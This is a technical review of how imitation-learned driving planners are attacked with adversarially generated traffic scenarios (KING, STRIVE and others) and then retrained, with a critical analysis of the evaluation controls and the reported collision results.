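# Fine-tuning imitation-learned driving planners on adversarially generated scenarios

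## How a planner trained by imitation is attacked and retrained

A driving planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the vehicle's future path and speed. Many planners learn by imitation. Engineers record a human driver, or a programmed expert in a simulator, and train a neural network to reproduce the recorded choices. Such recordings contain very few near-collisions, which make up less than 0.03% of real driving time according to a figure cited in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026). Researchers therefore create them with a scenario generator, which alters the motion of other road users until the ego vehicle, the one the planner drives, is likely to crash. They then work out what the planner should have done and fine-tune it on the answer, resuming training from its existing weights.

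### Imitation learning and covariate shift

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, is ordinary supervised learning. Each training example pairs an observation, such as camera images or a map with the surrounding vehicles, with the trajectory the expert drove next. Training reduces the difference between the expert's trajectory and the network's. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of training methods, describes behaviour cloning as the dominant approach for autonomous vehicles.

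Supervised learning assumes that a model will be used on data similar to its training data. A driving planner violates this assumption because its actions determine what it sees next. If it steers 20 cm too far left, the next observation shows a car 20 cm off centre. The expert's recordings seldom contain that view, so the planner's next output will probably be a little worse, and the error can grow with each step. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines covariate shift as this mismatch between the learner's trajectories and the expert's.

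Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad it can get. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the states that the expert visited, a run lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\pi$ the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert. The square appears because a mistake at any of the $T$ steps can spoil all the steps after it. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$ the bound allows 10 units of extra cost, against 0.1 if errors did not compound. This is a worst case. If the learner instead achieves error $\epsilon$ on the states that it visits itself, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add when the expert takes over straight afterwards.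 Drifting within a lane is cheap to put right, so $u$ is small. Braking late for a car that cuts in may be impossible to put right. The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, DAgger, is to let the learner drive, have the expert label the states it reaches, add those labels to the data and train again.

An open-loop test compares a plan with a recording without executing it, while a closed-loop test executes the plan and shows what happens as a result. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) treats low error on recorded data as necessary for good driving but insufficient evidence of it.

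A near-collision can present the planner with an observation that its training data lacks, even if the planner has not drifted. For example, another driver may pull out without looking when the ego vehicle has driven perfectly. Running DAgger in ordinary traffic would not help much because drivers there rarely do this, so the other driver's misbehavior has to be created deliberately.

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) was an early attempt to add collisions to imitation training, and it did so without changing how other drivers behaved. The team trained a planner at Waymo to imitate roughly 60 days of driving, but it still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. They then shifted the midpoint of the ego vehicle's recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned its heading by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original destination. Some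 of the altered paths ran into other vehicles, and the team kept these on purpose. They gave all altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones and added a loss for any overlap between the ego vehicle's predicted position and another road user. With these additions, the planner still collided in about half of 20 simulated approaches to a parked car. The collision rate fell to 10% only when the team also switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the training examples. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), a paper on closed-loop training, classifies the method as a remedy for covariate shift, which seems right because the danger comes from the ego vehicle's own swerve.

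### From ordinary traffic to a retrained planner

Later work moves the other cars, and most of the experiments on imitation-learned planners follow some version of the procedure in *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022). The procedure starts from ordinary simulated or recorded traffic. An optimiser adjusts the steering and acceleration of one or more surrounding vehicles, the simulation runs again with the planner driving, and a cost function scores the run. The cost falls as the nearest adversary gets closer to the ego vehicle and rises when adversaries hit each other or leave the road. The loop repeats until the planner crashes or the compute limit is reached. For a planner that reads camera images, every trial would need new video, so Seyam and colleagues attack a differentiable stand-in that takes little compute and contains the planner's own decision stage.

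Some of the resulting crashes are unavoidable for any driver. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, give the example of several cars squeezing the ego vehicle at once. Working with a rule-based planner, they ran a second optimisation that kept the attack fixed and searched for an ego trajectory that escaped it. They discarded the scenario if the search failed. Hanselmann and colleagues instead kept a scenario if a rule-based expert could drive through it safely. Seyam and colleagues required 4 m of clearance after a one-second reaction delay, and rejected the 15% of their attacks that did not meet this requirement.

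Whether a scenario counts as "solvable" therefore depends on the solver and what it knows. The expert in KING forecasts the adversaries with privileged information, so it can begin to slow down before an ordinary driver would see any reason to. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by requiring the ego vehicle to hold its original course until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable. The planner did about as well when retrained without this requirement.

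The planner then learns to copy the escape trajectory, which serves as the expert label. Researchers mix the labelled scenarios with regular data so that the planner can still drive normally, but the proportions vary widely. Generated material made up a ninth of the training samples for Zeng and colleagues and about 13.6% for Seyam and colleagues, who repeated each of their 50 scenes eight times to reach that share. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) combined 100 real scenes with 100 generated ones, which made up almost half of all frames.

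Fine-tuning itself uses the ordinary imitation loss. Call the regular dataset $D_{reg}$ and the generated one $D_{crit}$. Hanselmann and colleagues look for the network weights

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{(o,\,g,\,w)\,\sim\, D_{crit}\,\cup\, D_{reg}} \big[\, \lVert w - \pi_\omega(o, g) \rVert_1 \,\big]$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $g$ is the goal location, $w$ is the expert's next few waypoints, and $\pi_\omega(o,g)$ is the planner's predicted waypoints. If generated examples make up a share $\alpha$ of the mix, the average error over the mix is $\alpha$ times the average error on generated scenarios plus $1-\alpha$ times the average error on regular driving. Repeating the generated scenes therefore only raises $\alpha$.

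Nothing in this formula penalises a crash. The planner gets safer only to the extent that copying the labels makes it safer, and a trajectory that misses the label by half a metre adds the same loss whether or not the error causes a collision. Covariate shift also returns. Theocharous and colleagues render their training images from positions along the escape trajectory, so a planner that brakes slightly late will leave that trajectory and reach positions for which it has no label, while it is still trying to avoid the collision.

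Reinforcement learning on the same scenarios works differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, reward a driving policy (the usual word when the output is direct control) with

$$R = d - \eta c$$

at each step, where $d$ is the distance gained towards the destination, $c$ is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. There is no expert label. The policy tries actions, and training raises the expected sum of rewards over the run, in this case against attacks that the researchers renew throughout training. Such a policy practises in states that it reached by its own driving, and it can find escapes that no expert demonstrated. It can also settle on anything else that avoids the penalty, standing still included. An imitation-learned planner can become timid too, but mainly by copying timid labels. So a fall in crashes for a reinforcement-learning policy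 is weak evidence about what the same scenarios would do for an imitation-learned planner.

### A crash avoided by accident

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s towards a crossing point 30 m ahead, and a scripted car occupies that point from 2.6 to 3.4 seconds after the start. The ego vehicle arrives at 3.0 seconds and crashes. Now suppose retraining only lowers the planner's speed to 8 m/s. The ego vehicle then arrives at 3.75 seconds, 0.35 seconds after the car has cleared the point.

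The planner no longer collides, but it would have driven exactly the same way on an empty road. Any steady speed below about 8.8 m/s or above about 11.5 m/s avoids the collision, so a more reckless planner would also pass.

An adversary that is allowed to adapt can restore the crash by delaying the car by only 0.75 seconds. The car then occupies the crossing point from 3.35 to 4.15 seconds, and the ego vehicle drives into it again. Any delay between 0.35 and 1.15 seconds would work. A planner that had learned to react to the car would be much harder to make crash. Braking at 4 m/s² from 10 m/s, it needs 12.5 m to stop, so it can travel 17.5 m before it has to start braking. If the car is in view by then, the exact delay hardly matters.

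### Five tests and their controls

Researchers usually hold back some of their generated scenarios from fine-tuning and test the retrained planner on those. The scenarios are frozen, meaning that the other vehicles replay fixed trajectories whatever the retrained planner does. This test takes the least effort to run, but its results are the easiest to misread. The generator saved these scenarios because the original planner crashed in them, so that planner's collision rate is at or near 100%, and almost any change to its timing will lower the rate. A matched control, which repeats the fine-tuning without the adversarial scenarios, measures how much of the drop comes from this effect. Hanselmann and colleagues warn that a mere change of driving style may solve some frozen scenarios. They found that fine-tuning on regular data alone cut collisions from 100% to 57%.

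A fresh adversary is an attack that researchers optimise anew against the retrained planner, so the planner cannot escape it through lucky timing. The attack's success rate still depends on the computing budget and the starting scenes, so researchers also need to optimise a fresh adversary against the control planner with the same budget.

Testing on scenarios from a different generator shows whether the planner has only adapted to one method's style of attack. A planner that drives more slowly in general may do better against several generators. If the control has slowed down just as much, any improvement from slower driving can't be attributed to the adversarial scenarios.

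Tests on recorded traffic, with no generated scenarios, measure whether the planner collides less in situations that real drivers encountered. These tests commonly use log replay, in which other road users repeat their recorded motion and do not react, so a following car can hit an ego vehicle that slows down sensibly. The control matters here because the regular part of the training mix often comes from the same dataset as the test, and more training on it could improve the score even without the adversarial scenarios.

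Researchers also test whether fine-tuning has made the planner worse at regular driving. They measure collisions in traffic without generated attacks, along with progress, hard braking and route completion, the share of the planned route that the ego vehicle covers. They can use the same recordings as in the recorded-traffic test. Any fine-tuning can make a planner slightly worse, so without the control they can't tell whether the adversarial scenarios were responsible.

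Zeng and colleagues ran a well-controlled comparison on Diffusion Planner, an imitation-learned planner that takes the positions of other vehicles as input, not camera images. They trained every version on a replay of the planner's original data and varied what they added to it. They counted a run as a failure if the ego vehicle caused a collision or left the road.

| Added to the replayed data | Failures, same generator | Failures, second generator | Failures, same scenes without attacks | Progress relative to control |
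|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (matched control) | 36.8% | 55.3% | 5.4% | – |
| The scenes before the attack edits | 40.5% | 57.7% | 4.9% | +0.013 |
| Attacks, default label | 34.0% | 53.4% | 3.3% | −0.011 |
| Attacks, label with a 1.5 s headway | 26.7% | 46.5% | 1.8% | −0.037 |

Training on the attacks with the default label lowered the failure rate by 2.8 percentage points relative to the control. This may overstate the benefit, because Zeng and colleagues chose test scenarios in which the published planner or the control failed or came close to the attacker. Training on nearly the same attacks with a label that keeps 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead lowered the failure rate by a further 7.3 points, and the choice of test scenarios does not affect this comparison. The planner trained with this label made about 3% less progress in the scenes without attacks. On 60 ordinary recorded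 drives, its progress stayed within 0.01 of the control's and the failure rate did not change. The training scenarios covered only cut-ins and braking lead vehicles on highways, and the retrained planner was not tested against attacks that adapt to it, which remain future work.

Theocharous and colleagues tested two camera-based imitation-learned planners in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator independent of the one that produced their training scenes. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. UniAD's changed little, from 66.7% to 65.2%, although its open-loop collision score on held-out generated scenes had improved from 9.6% to 3.6%. They had also given SparseDrive extra candidate manoeuvres, so they tested whether these explained its gain and found that, without fine-tuning, they raised the collision rate to 57.0%. They reported results from the second of five training epochs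 because closed-loop performance peaked there, which will have lowered the reported collision rate if they used NeuroNCAP to choose the epoch. SparseDrive's drop of 24 points is large, and the generated scenes probably account for a good part of it, but how much is unknown because they did not test a version fine-tuned on the 100 real scenes alone.

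## KING: an imitation-learned planner retrained on simulated collisions

Hanselmann and colleagues designed KING to attack planners trained by imitation. They ran the whole cycle of attack, expert labeling and retraining on a network called AIM-BEV. The original training data and some of the tests came from CARLA, an open-source simulator with artificial towns and traffic. The researchers ran the attacks on AIM-BEV, and the expert's drives through the resulting scenarios, in their own simpler simulator, which used CARLA's town maps.

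### AIM-BEV and the expert it copies

AIM-BEV's input is a bird's-eye-view grid of 192 by 192 pixels that shows the road, the lanes and the other vehicles, rather than camera images. At five pixels per metre, the grid covers about 38 m by 38 m ahead of the car and to each side, but not behind it. The simulator draws the grid from the true positions of all vehicles, so perception errors do not cause any of AIM-BEV's crashes.

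A small convolutional network compresses the grid, and a recurrent network predicts four waypoints, half a second apart, that lead towards a goal location. Two controllers convert the waypoints into steering and throttle. The planner takes only a single frame as input (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, *Supplementary Material for KING*, 2022), so a parked car and a car crossing at 5 m/s can produce the same grid.

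The demonstrations came from a programmed expert, which drove for 12.6 hours in six CARLA towns and produced 91,000 training samples. The expert drives at 4 m/s on the road and 5 m/s (18 km/h) in junctions. It reads the exact state of every vehicle within 30 m and projects each one forward with its current throttle and steering held constant, by one second on open road and four seconds in a junction. If another vehicle's projected outline overlaps its own, the expert sets its target speed to zero. It avoids collisions only by braking, which is usually enough at these speeds because a car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 5 m/s stops in about 3 m.

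### How the attack finds a collision

KING starts from a harmless 20-second scene in which one, two or four other cars drive past the ego vehicle. Each of these cars follows one steering and one acceleration command at each of 80 time steps, so with four cars the optimiser adjusts 640 numbers. A kinematic bicycle model turns the commands into motion. It treats a car as one front wheel and one rear wheel on a rigid frame, which rules out impossible moves such as sliding sideways.

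After each simulated run the optimiser changes the commands to lower the cost

$$C = \phi_{col}^{ego} + \lambda\,\phi_{col}^{adv} + \gamma\,\phi_{dev}^{adv}$$

The term that produces crashes is

$$\phi_{col}^{ego} = \min_{i}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} d(s_t^0, s_t^i)$$

where $d$ is the gap between the outlines of the ego vehicle (index 0) and car $i$ at time $t$, and $T$ is the number of time steps. Because of the minimum, the term pulls in only the car with the smallest average gap. Hanselmann and colleagues wanted to avoid scenes in which several cars leave their paths at once to hit the ego vehicle. The term $\phi_{col}^{adv}$ rises when two of the other cars come within 1.25 m of each other, and $\phi_{dev}^{adv}$ rises when a corner of one of them nears the edge of the road. An attack succeeds if the ego vehicle crashes while the other cars stay on the road and do not hit each other.

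To lower the cost, the optimiser needs to know how a command $a$ that car $i$ carries out early in the scene affects a later gap $d_t$. The effect has two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d} d_t}{\mathrm{d} a} = \frac{\partial d_t}{\partial s_t^i}\,\frac{\mathrm{d} s_t^i}{\mathrm{d} a} \;+\; \frac{\partial d_t}{\partial s_t^0}\,\frac{\mathrm{d} s_t^0}{\mathrm{d} a}$$

The left-hand product comes from the car's own movement, and the bicycle model is enough to calculate it. The right-hand product comes from the ego vehicle's reaction, and calculating it requires working backwards through the planner's network and the program that draws its input. KING leaves out the right-hand product. The planner still reacts, because the simulation runs again after every update, but the optimiser calculates each change to the commands without accounting for that reaction.

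With the shortcut, KING found a valid collision in 82.5% of 240 test scenes, given three minutes of GPU time per scene. With the full gradient, it found one in 79.2%, since each iteration took about 1.7 times as long. The best black-box method, an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES that tries commands and observes only the resulting cost, reached 68.3%. The shortcut also works on planners whose input comes from a renderer without gradients. Hanselmann and colleagues used it to attack TransFuser, an imitation-learned planner that takes camera and lidar data, and TransFuser crashed in about 80% of the scenes. They did not retrain TransFuser, so their retraining results apply only to a planner with perfect perception.

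KING does not always produce sensible traffic. *ReGentS* (Yin, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt it in Waymax, a simulator based on recorded real traffic, and traced several faults to the term $\phi_{col}^{ego}$. One fault comes from averaging each vehicle's distance from the ego vehicle over the whole scene. Suppose a parked car stays about 6 m from the ego vehicle throughout, while a turning car averages 15 m but passes within 1 m. A small change to the turning car would cause a crash, but the optimiser works on the parked car because its average distance is lower.

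Another fault affects cars ahead of the ego vehicle that point slightly away from its path. Turning such a car further away slows its forward progress, which shortens the gap to the ego vehicle behind it. The optimiser therefore turns it further, each update strengthens the effect, and the car ends up swinging from side to side. Cars that start behind the ego vehicle tend to line up with it and hit it from behind. Yin and colleagues consider such collisions almost impossible to avoid in dense traffic and of little use for training.

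The expert filter in KING should remove most collisions that no driver could avoid. With four adversaries, the expert found a safe way through about 76% of the successful attacks, and Hanselmann and colleagues discarded the rest. The filter does not remove strange driving, however. The failures they show include cars that wander into the opposing lane or change lanes for no reason, even when they never come near the ego vehicle.

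### Retraining on about 300 scenarios

To build the training set, Hanselmann and colleagues attacked AIM-BEV with four cars at a time on routes through junctions in four of the CARLA towns. They kept about 300 collisions that the expert could avoid. They held out 20% of these for testing, split by the ego vehicle's start location so no test route begins where a training route does.

The expert's drives through the solvable scenarios gave about 8,000 labelled samples. Hanselmann and colleagues filled each training batch with 40% critical samples, which came from the attacks, and 60% regular samples. Since there were more than eleven times as many regular samples, each critical sample came up about 7.6 times as often as each regular one. They kept the L1 loss from the original training, which is the sum of absolute differences between the predicted and expert waypoints.

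The mix of regular and critical samples matters more than usual here because the expert has information that AIM-BEV lacks. The expert brakes for a car that is about to cross and drives past a parked one, but the two can look identical in AIM-BEV's input. When the same input occurs with different labels, the L1 loss is lowest at the median label. Suppose that, for a particular view of a junction, the expert brakes in 30% of the regular samples and 90% of the critical ones. If 60% of the samples are regular and 40% critical, the expert brakes in 54% of them, so the planner minimizes its loss by always braking. If only 10% were critical, the expert would brake in 36%, and the planner would minimize its loss by always driving on.

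Retraining could therefore have taught AIM-BEV to stop when it saw certain arrangements of traffic, whether or not the other car was a threat. Hanselmann and colleagues do not report speeds or braking rates for the retrained planner that would show whether this happened.

### The results

The evaluation compares four versions of AIM-BEV on the held-out KING scenarios and on 82 routes in Town10, another CARLA town. Route completion, infraction score and driving score come from the Town10 routes. The infraction score starts at 1 for each route and falls with every offence, for example to 0.6 after one collision with a vehicle. The driving score is each route's completion multiplied by its infraction score, averaged over the routes.

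| Fine-tuning data | Collisions, held-out KING | Collisions, Town10 | Town10 routes with a collision (of 82) | Route completion | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original planner) | 100% | 17.5% | 14.3 | 93.9% | 0.92 | 86.7 |
| Regular only (matched control) | 57.1% | 19.5% | 16 | 95.7% | 0.90 | 86.9 |
| Critical only | 28.6% | 6.1% | 5 | 91.9% | 0.96 | 88.4 |
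| Critical and regular | 28.6% | 8.1% | 6.7 | 94.4% | 0.96 | 90.2 |

The route counts are conversions from the percentages. Some are fractions because each rate is an average over three evaluations.

### Why the held-out scenarios flatter the planner

The held-out set probably contained 56 or 63 scenarios, though neither the paper nor the supplement gives the exact number. It was a fifth of about 300 scenarios, or about 60. The reported collision rates of 57.14% and 28.57% are four sevenths and two sevenths, and in a set of about that size, only a multiple of seven can produce them. If the set contained 63 scenarios, the original planner crashed in all 63, the control in 36, and each of the two planners trained on critical data in 18.

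These scenarios are frozen, and the original planner collides in 100% of them only because of how Hanselmann and colleagues selected them. The control, which was trained further on regular data, avoided collisions in 27 of the 63, but it did no better than the original planner in Town10, with 16 collisions against about 14. Much of its gain on the frozen scenarios therefore probably came from small changes in speed or path, like the car slowing from 10 to 8 m/s in the earlier example, rather than from safer driving overall.

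Collisions fell by 71 percentage points, and the control accounts for 43 of them. The critical data accounts for at most the remaining 29 points, which still halves collisions relative to the control, from 36 to 18 out of 63. That difference is about three standard errors, so the choice of test scenarios is unlikely to explain it.

Luck may still explain some of the result. The critical samples were new to AIM-BEV, and many presumably had braking labels, while the control trained only on data the network had already seen for 350 epochs. Training on critical data therefore probably changed AIM-BEV's driving more than the control's training did. A larger change makes the planner more likely to avoid hitting a car on a fixed trajectory by chance, even if it has not learned to react to that car. Comparing the planners' speeds would have helped test this, as would rerunning each frozen scenario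 with the adversary delayed by about half a second.

The reported spread in collision rate on these scenarios is zero for every version, but it covers only three evaluation seeds, which are repeated tests of the same trained network. Because the scenarios are frozen, little variation is expected between those tests. Hanselmann and colleagues report no repeats of the fine-tuning itself, so the spread does not show how much the collision rate would change if the network were fine-tuned again.

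### Fewer collisions in Town10

The Town10 test avoids most of these problems. Its routes are 80 to 100 m long and lead through junctions in a town absent from both AIM-BEV's original training data and the KING scenarios. Hanselmann and colleagues filled the town with 156 background vehicles, the most that CARLA allowed there, and placed a hand-crafted scenario on each route in which several vehicles enter the junction at the same time from different directions. They did not optimise these scenarios against AIM-BEV or select the routes on which it crashed. They did choose Town10 because it had been the hardest town in early tests, but the control's score does not suggest that the original planner had merely been unlucky there.

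AIM-BEV collided on 16 routes after fine-tuning on regular data and on about 7 after fine-tuning on the mixture. The regular data already included hand-crafted CARLA scenarios, so the control was also trained on such events. The expert collided on 3 routes, which is roughly the best we could expect from a planner that copies it. If the routes count as independent samples, the difference between 16 and 7 is a little over two standard errors. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Like the held-out result, it seems to come from a single fine-tuning run for each version. The difference between the mixture and critical data alone is less than two routes, too small to say which avoids collisions better.

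Route completion doesn't show whether AIM-BEV became safer just by driving more slowly. It falls when the car gets stuck or leaves its route, but a slow car that reaches the end still scores 100%. In the supplement, Hanselmann and colleagues report that they set the expert's speed higher in junctions than elsewhere because crossing them swiftly made collisions less likely. If the same is true of AIM-BEV, driving more slowly everywhere would not have prevented nine collisions in a test made up of junctions, though stopping before a junction whenever it looked busy might have.

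Extra training at junctions could also explain some of the improvement, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. Every KING scenario and every Town10 route takes place at a junction, whereas the regular data also cover roads away from junctions. The planners trained on critical data therefore got extra examples of an expert yielding at junctions, which the control did not. Some of the improvement might have appeared without any attack. Fine-tuning AIM-BEV on the same junction scenes as they were before KING altered them would test this. Zeng and colleagues later included a similar comparison for Diffusion Planner, and the unaltered scenes did not make it safer. That is some reason to credit the attacks here too, although Diffusion Planner is a different network and their scenarios took place on highways.

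### The cost to other driving

With critical data alone, route completion in Town10 fell from 93.9% to 91.9%, equal to about one and a half routes out of 82. A planner that had learned to stop and stay put would have lost far more. Adding regular data raised route completion to 94.4%, slightly above the original planner but 1.2 points below the control. Hanselmann and colleagues recommend the mixture because it had the best driving score, 90.2 against the expert's 92.8.

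Town10 tests driving at crowded junctions, however, and there is less evidence about ordinary traffic. Before any fine-tuning, Hanselmann and colleagues ran AIM-BEV on routes of up to 3 km, most with sparser traffic, and its collision rate was only 2.4%. They report no result on these routes for the retrained planner. They did test the retrained planner on Longest6, a benchmark of long routes through cities, countryside and highways at CARLA's maximum traffic density. Fine-tuning on the mixture raised the driving score from 35.4 to 38.8. The spreads over repeated evaluations were 1.6 and 3.0, and there was no control, so the increase may well be noise. The scores give no sign, though, that retraining made AIM-BEV drive worse overall.

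These results are for a car that drives at up to about 18 km/h. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 24 m to stop, so a planner with a 38 m view has far less room to brake late than at 18 km/h. The expert might also solve fewer of the attacks at the higher speed, since it never swerves.

### No fresh attack on the retrained planner

Hanselmann and colleagues do not report running KING again on the retrained AIM-BEV in the paper or its supplement. Their results therefore don't show whether the retrained planner is harder to make crash or has only stopped crashing in the scenarios that KING had found before. At three minutes per route, testing this on 80 routes would have taken at most four hours on a single GPU, or twice that if the control were attacked as well.

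KING's shortcut might make such a test too easy to pass. Hanselmann and colleagues expect the ego vehicle's reaction to matter more once a planner is robust to attacks. If a retrained planner brakes whenever a car edges towards it, the gap may grow again, and an optimiser that ignores the braking will keep making updates that do not work. A low success rate could then mean that the attack had become weaker. Repeating the attack with the full gradient would help to check this, and is possible with AIM-BEV because its network and input grid are differentiable.

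*SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems* in March 2026, does not fill the gap. It attacks AIM-BEV and TransFuser++, a newer version of TransFuser, using a cost function much like KING's plus a term for the difference in speed between the ego vehicle and an adversary. With one adversary, it reports a success rate of 86.25%, the same figure Hanselmann and colleagues published for KING. With four, it reaches 80.0% against KING's 78.75%, a difference of one route out of 80.

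Wang and colleagues also describe their scenarios as more diverse than KING's, which would be useful in a training set. They sort the collisions into ten types and report an entropy of 2.84 bits, a measure of how evenly the collisions are spread across the types. But 52% of the collisions are of one type, a side collision on a curved road, which limits the entropy over ten types to about 2.5 bits. Either the two figures come from different sets of scenarios or one of them is wrong.

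Wang and colleagues go further in their introduction and say the scenarios significantly improve how well driving systems handle complex environments, but their experiments measure only the attacks. They did not fine-tune either planner on the new scenarios, and the AIM-BEV they attacked had not been through KING's retraining.

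## STRIVE: a rule-based planner tuned on generated collisions

Rempe and colleagues used their scenario generator, STRIVE, to improve a rule-based planner, which drives by hand-written rules and a few adjustable numbers called hyperparameters. They ran a grid search, trying 432 combinations of these numbers in simulation and keeping the one with the fewest crashes. The planner has no network weights to fine-tune and copies no expert labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about planners trained by imitation, but they clearly show how preparing a planner for dangerous scenes can make its regular driving worse.

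The planner follows a map of lane centrelines. Five times a second it predicts how other vehicles will move along their lanes, generates candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle and estimates each candidate's probability of collision. It picks the candidate that covers the most distance among those with a collision probability below a threshold. If none is below the threshold, it picks the one least likely to collide. The grid search varied the threshold from 0.05 to 0.2, the top speed from 12.5 to 20 m/s and the maximum acceleration from 3.0 to 4.5 m/s², along with the parameters of the collision estimate.

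Grid search has one advantage over imitation because it runs every setting in closed loop and counts the crashes, whereas the loss in KING only measures the distance from a label. But grid search can choose only among 432 versions of the same planner, none of which can change lanes.

### Searching a learned model of traffic

STRIVE starts with eight-second scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of traffic recorded in Boston and Singapore. It keeps the first two seconds of each scene as recorded and rewrites the other six. To do this, it adjusts the inputs of a neural network that has learned how real traffic moves, whereas KING adjusts each car's controls directly.

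The network is a conditional variational autoencoder. In training, an encoder compresses each vehicle's recorded future into 32 numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder reconstructs the trajectory from them. A prior learns which latent vectors are likely given the vehicle's past and the map. The decoder calculates each vehicle's next acceleration from the state of all vehicles, then passes it through a bicycle model like KING's. Changing one latent vector therefore changes a whole manoeuvre, and other vehicles can respond to it.

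To produce a crash, STRIVE searches for latent vectors $Z$ of the other vehicles that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{prior} + \mathcal{L}_{init} + \mathcal{L}_{coll}$$

The first term pulls vehicles towards the ego vehicle:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \sum_{i}\sum_{t} \delta_t^i\, \lVert y_t^i - \hat{y}_t \rVert^2, \qquad \delta_t^i = \frac{\exp(-\lVert y_t^i - \hat{y}_t \rVert)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{s} \exp(-\lVert y_s^j - \hat{y}_s \rVert)}$$

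Here $y_t^i$ is the position of vehicle $i$ at time $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ is the estimated position of the ego vehicle. The weight $\delta_t^i$ is largest for the vehicle and time step closest to a collision. This weighting avoids the fault that Yin and colleagues found in KING, where averaging over the whole scene can make the optimiser work on the wrong car. If a parked car stays 8 m from the ego vehicle for all 12 time steps while a turning car passes within 4 m once, the turning car gets at least four fifths of the weight.

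The other terms penalise latent vectors that are unlikely under the prior, large changes from the original scene, collisions among the other vehicles and driving off the road. Rempe and colleagues found that a strong prior penalty made it hard for any vehicle to hit the ego vehicle, because the training data contain no collisions, so they weakened the penalty by a factor of up to 200 for the likely attacker. The background traffic stays ordinary, but the attacker can still drive strangely, and it left the drivable area in 13.3% of the collisions with the rule-based planner.

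The search needs gradients, but STRIVE treats the planner as a black box that provides none. It therefore gives the ego vehicle a latent vector too. At each step, the planner drives through the current scene, and the optimiser adjusts this vector so that the decoded ego trajectory matches the planner's. The decoded trajectory then serves as a differentiable stand-in. By the end of the search, the two trajectories differed by 1.23 m, for a car about 4 m long. Because vehicles in the decoder respond to one another, the stand-in can also capture some of the ego vehicle's reaction, which KING's shortcut leaves out. However, the decoder learned those reactions from recorded drivers, who may not react as the planner does.

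Rempe and colleagues selected just under 500 scenes in which another vehicle could plausibly reach the ego vehicle. The planner crashed in 1.2% of the original recorded scenes and in 27.4% after STRIVE modified them. STRIVE took six to seven minutes to generate a scene with ten vehicles. Zhang and colleagues later measured about 153 seconds per scene for STRIVE and at most 3.3 seconds for their own generator, CAT.

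### What the escape search can and cannot establish

To test whether a scenario is solvable, STRIVE adjusts the ego vehicle's latent vector to find a trajectory that avoids every collision. The search covers eight seconds, two more than the attack, so that the trajectory does not end just before another crash. It succeeded for 86.8% of the collisions. Rempe and colleagues use these trajectories only to filter scenarios, not as expert labels.

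The search has access to the whole attack in advance. In one example, the ego vehicle escapes by never entering the roundabout where the crash would happen, although no driver could yet have seen a threat. The filter can also be too strict, since some of the scenarios it rejected were solvable. Where the search failed, an average of 11.8% of the planner's settings still avoided the collision, compared with 29.8% where it succeeded.

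### Fewer crashes, at higher speed

The team first tuned the planner with a grid search on 800 regular nuScenes scenes. They generated attacks against both the tuned and untuned planners, then repeated the grid search on regular and challenging scenes together. The results below come from held-out nuScenes scenes. Crash speed is the relative speed of the two vehicles at impact.

| Planner version | Collisions, challenging | Collisions, regular | Crash speed, challenging | Acceleration, challenging | Acceleration, regular |
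|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on regular scenes | 68.6% | 4.6% | 10.5 m/s | 2.26 m/s² | 1.96 m/s² |
| Tuned on regular and challenging scenes | 51.4% | 6.0% | 13.9 m/s | 2.50 m/s² | 2.29 m/s² |
| Two modes, learned switch | 54.3% | 4.6% | 10.9 m/s | 2.55 m/s² | 2.02 m/s² |
| Two modes, perfect switch | 54.3% | 4.6% | 10.4 m/s | 2.39 m/s² | 1.96 m/s² |

Adding challenging scenes to the tuning data cut collisions on such scenes by 17 percentage points. The test set was probably small. All the collision rates on challenging scenes are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that there were 35 scenarios or a multiple of 35. With 35 scenarios, crashes would have fallen from 24 to 18, a drop of about 1.5 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples. Both versions of the planner drove the same scenarios, so the comparison is somewhat more reliable than that figure suggests.

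The planner tuned on regular scenes is almost a matched control, since it went through the same grid search without the generated collisions. But some of the attacks in the tuning set targeted that planner. If Rempe and colleagues built the test attacks in the same way, its crash rate is inflated, and switching to almost any other setting could have prevented some crashes. On average, 29.8% of settings avoided a given tuning scenario with a known escape, which gives a rough idea of how many. That average apparently includes scenarios in which every setting crashed. The team removed such scenarios from the test set, so an arbitrary setting would probably avoid more than 29.8% there. The planner tuned on regular scenes avoided 31.4% of the test scenarios, and the one tuned on both regular scenes and generated collisions avoided 48.6%. Rempe and colleagues do not report the average for all 432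 settings on the test scenarios, which would show how much of this gain came from the tuning. They also do not report a fresh attack on the tuned planner.

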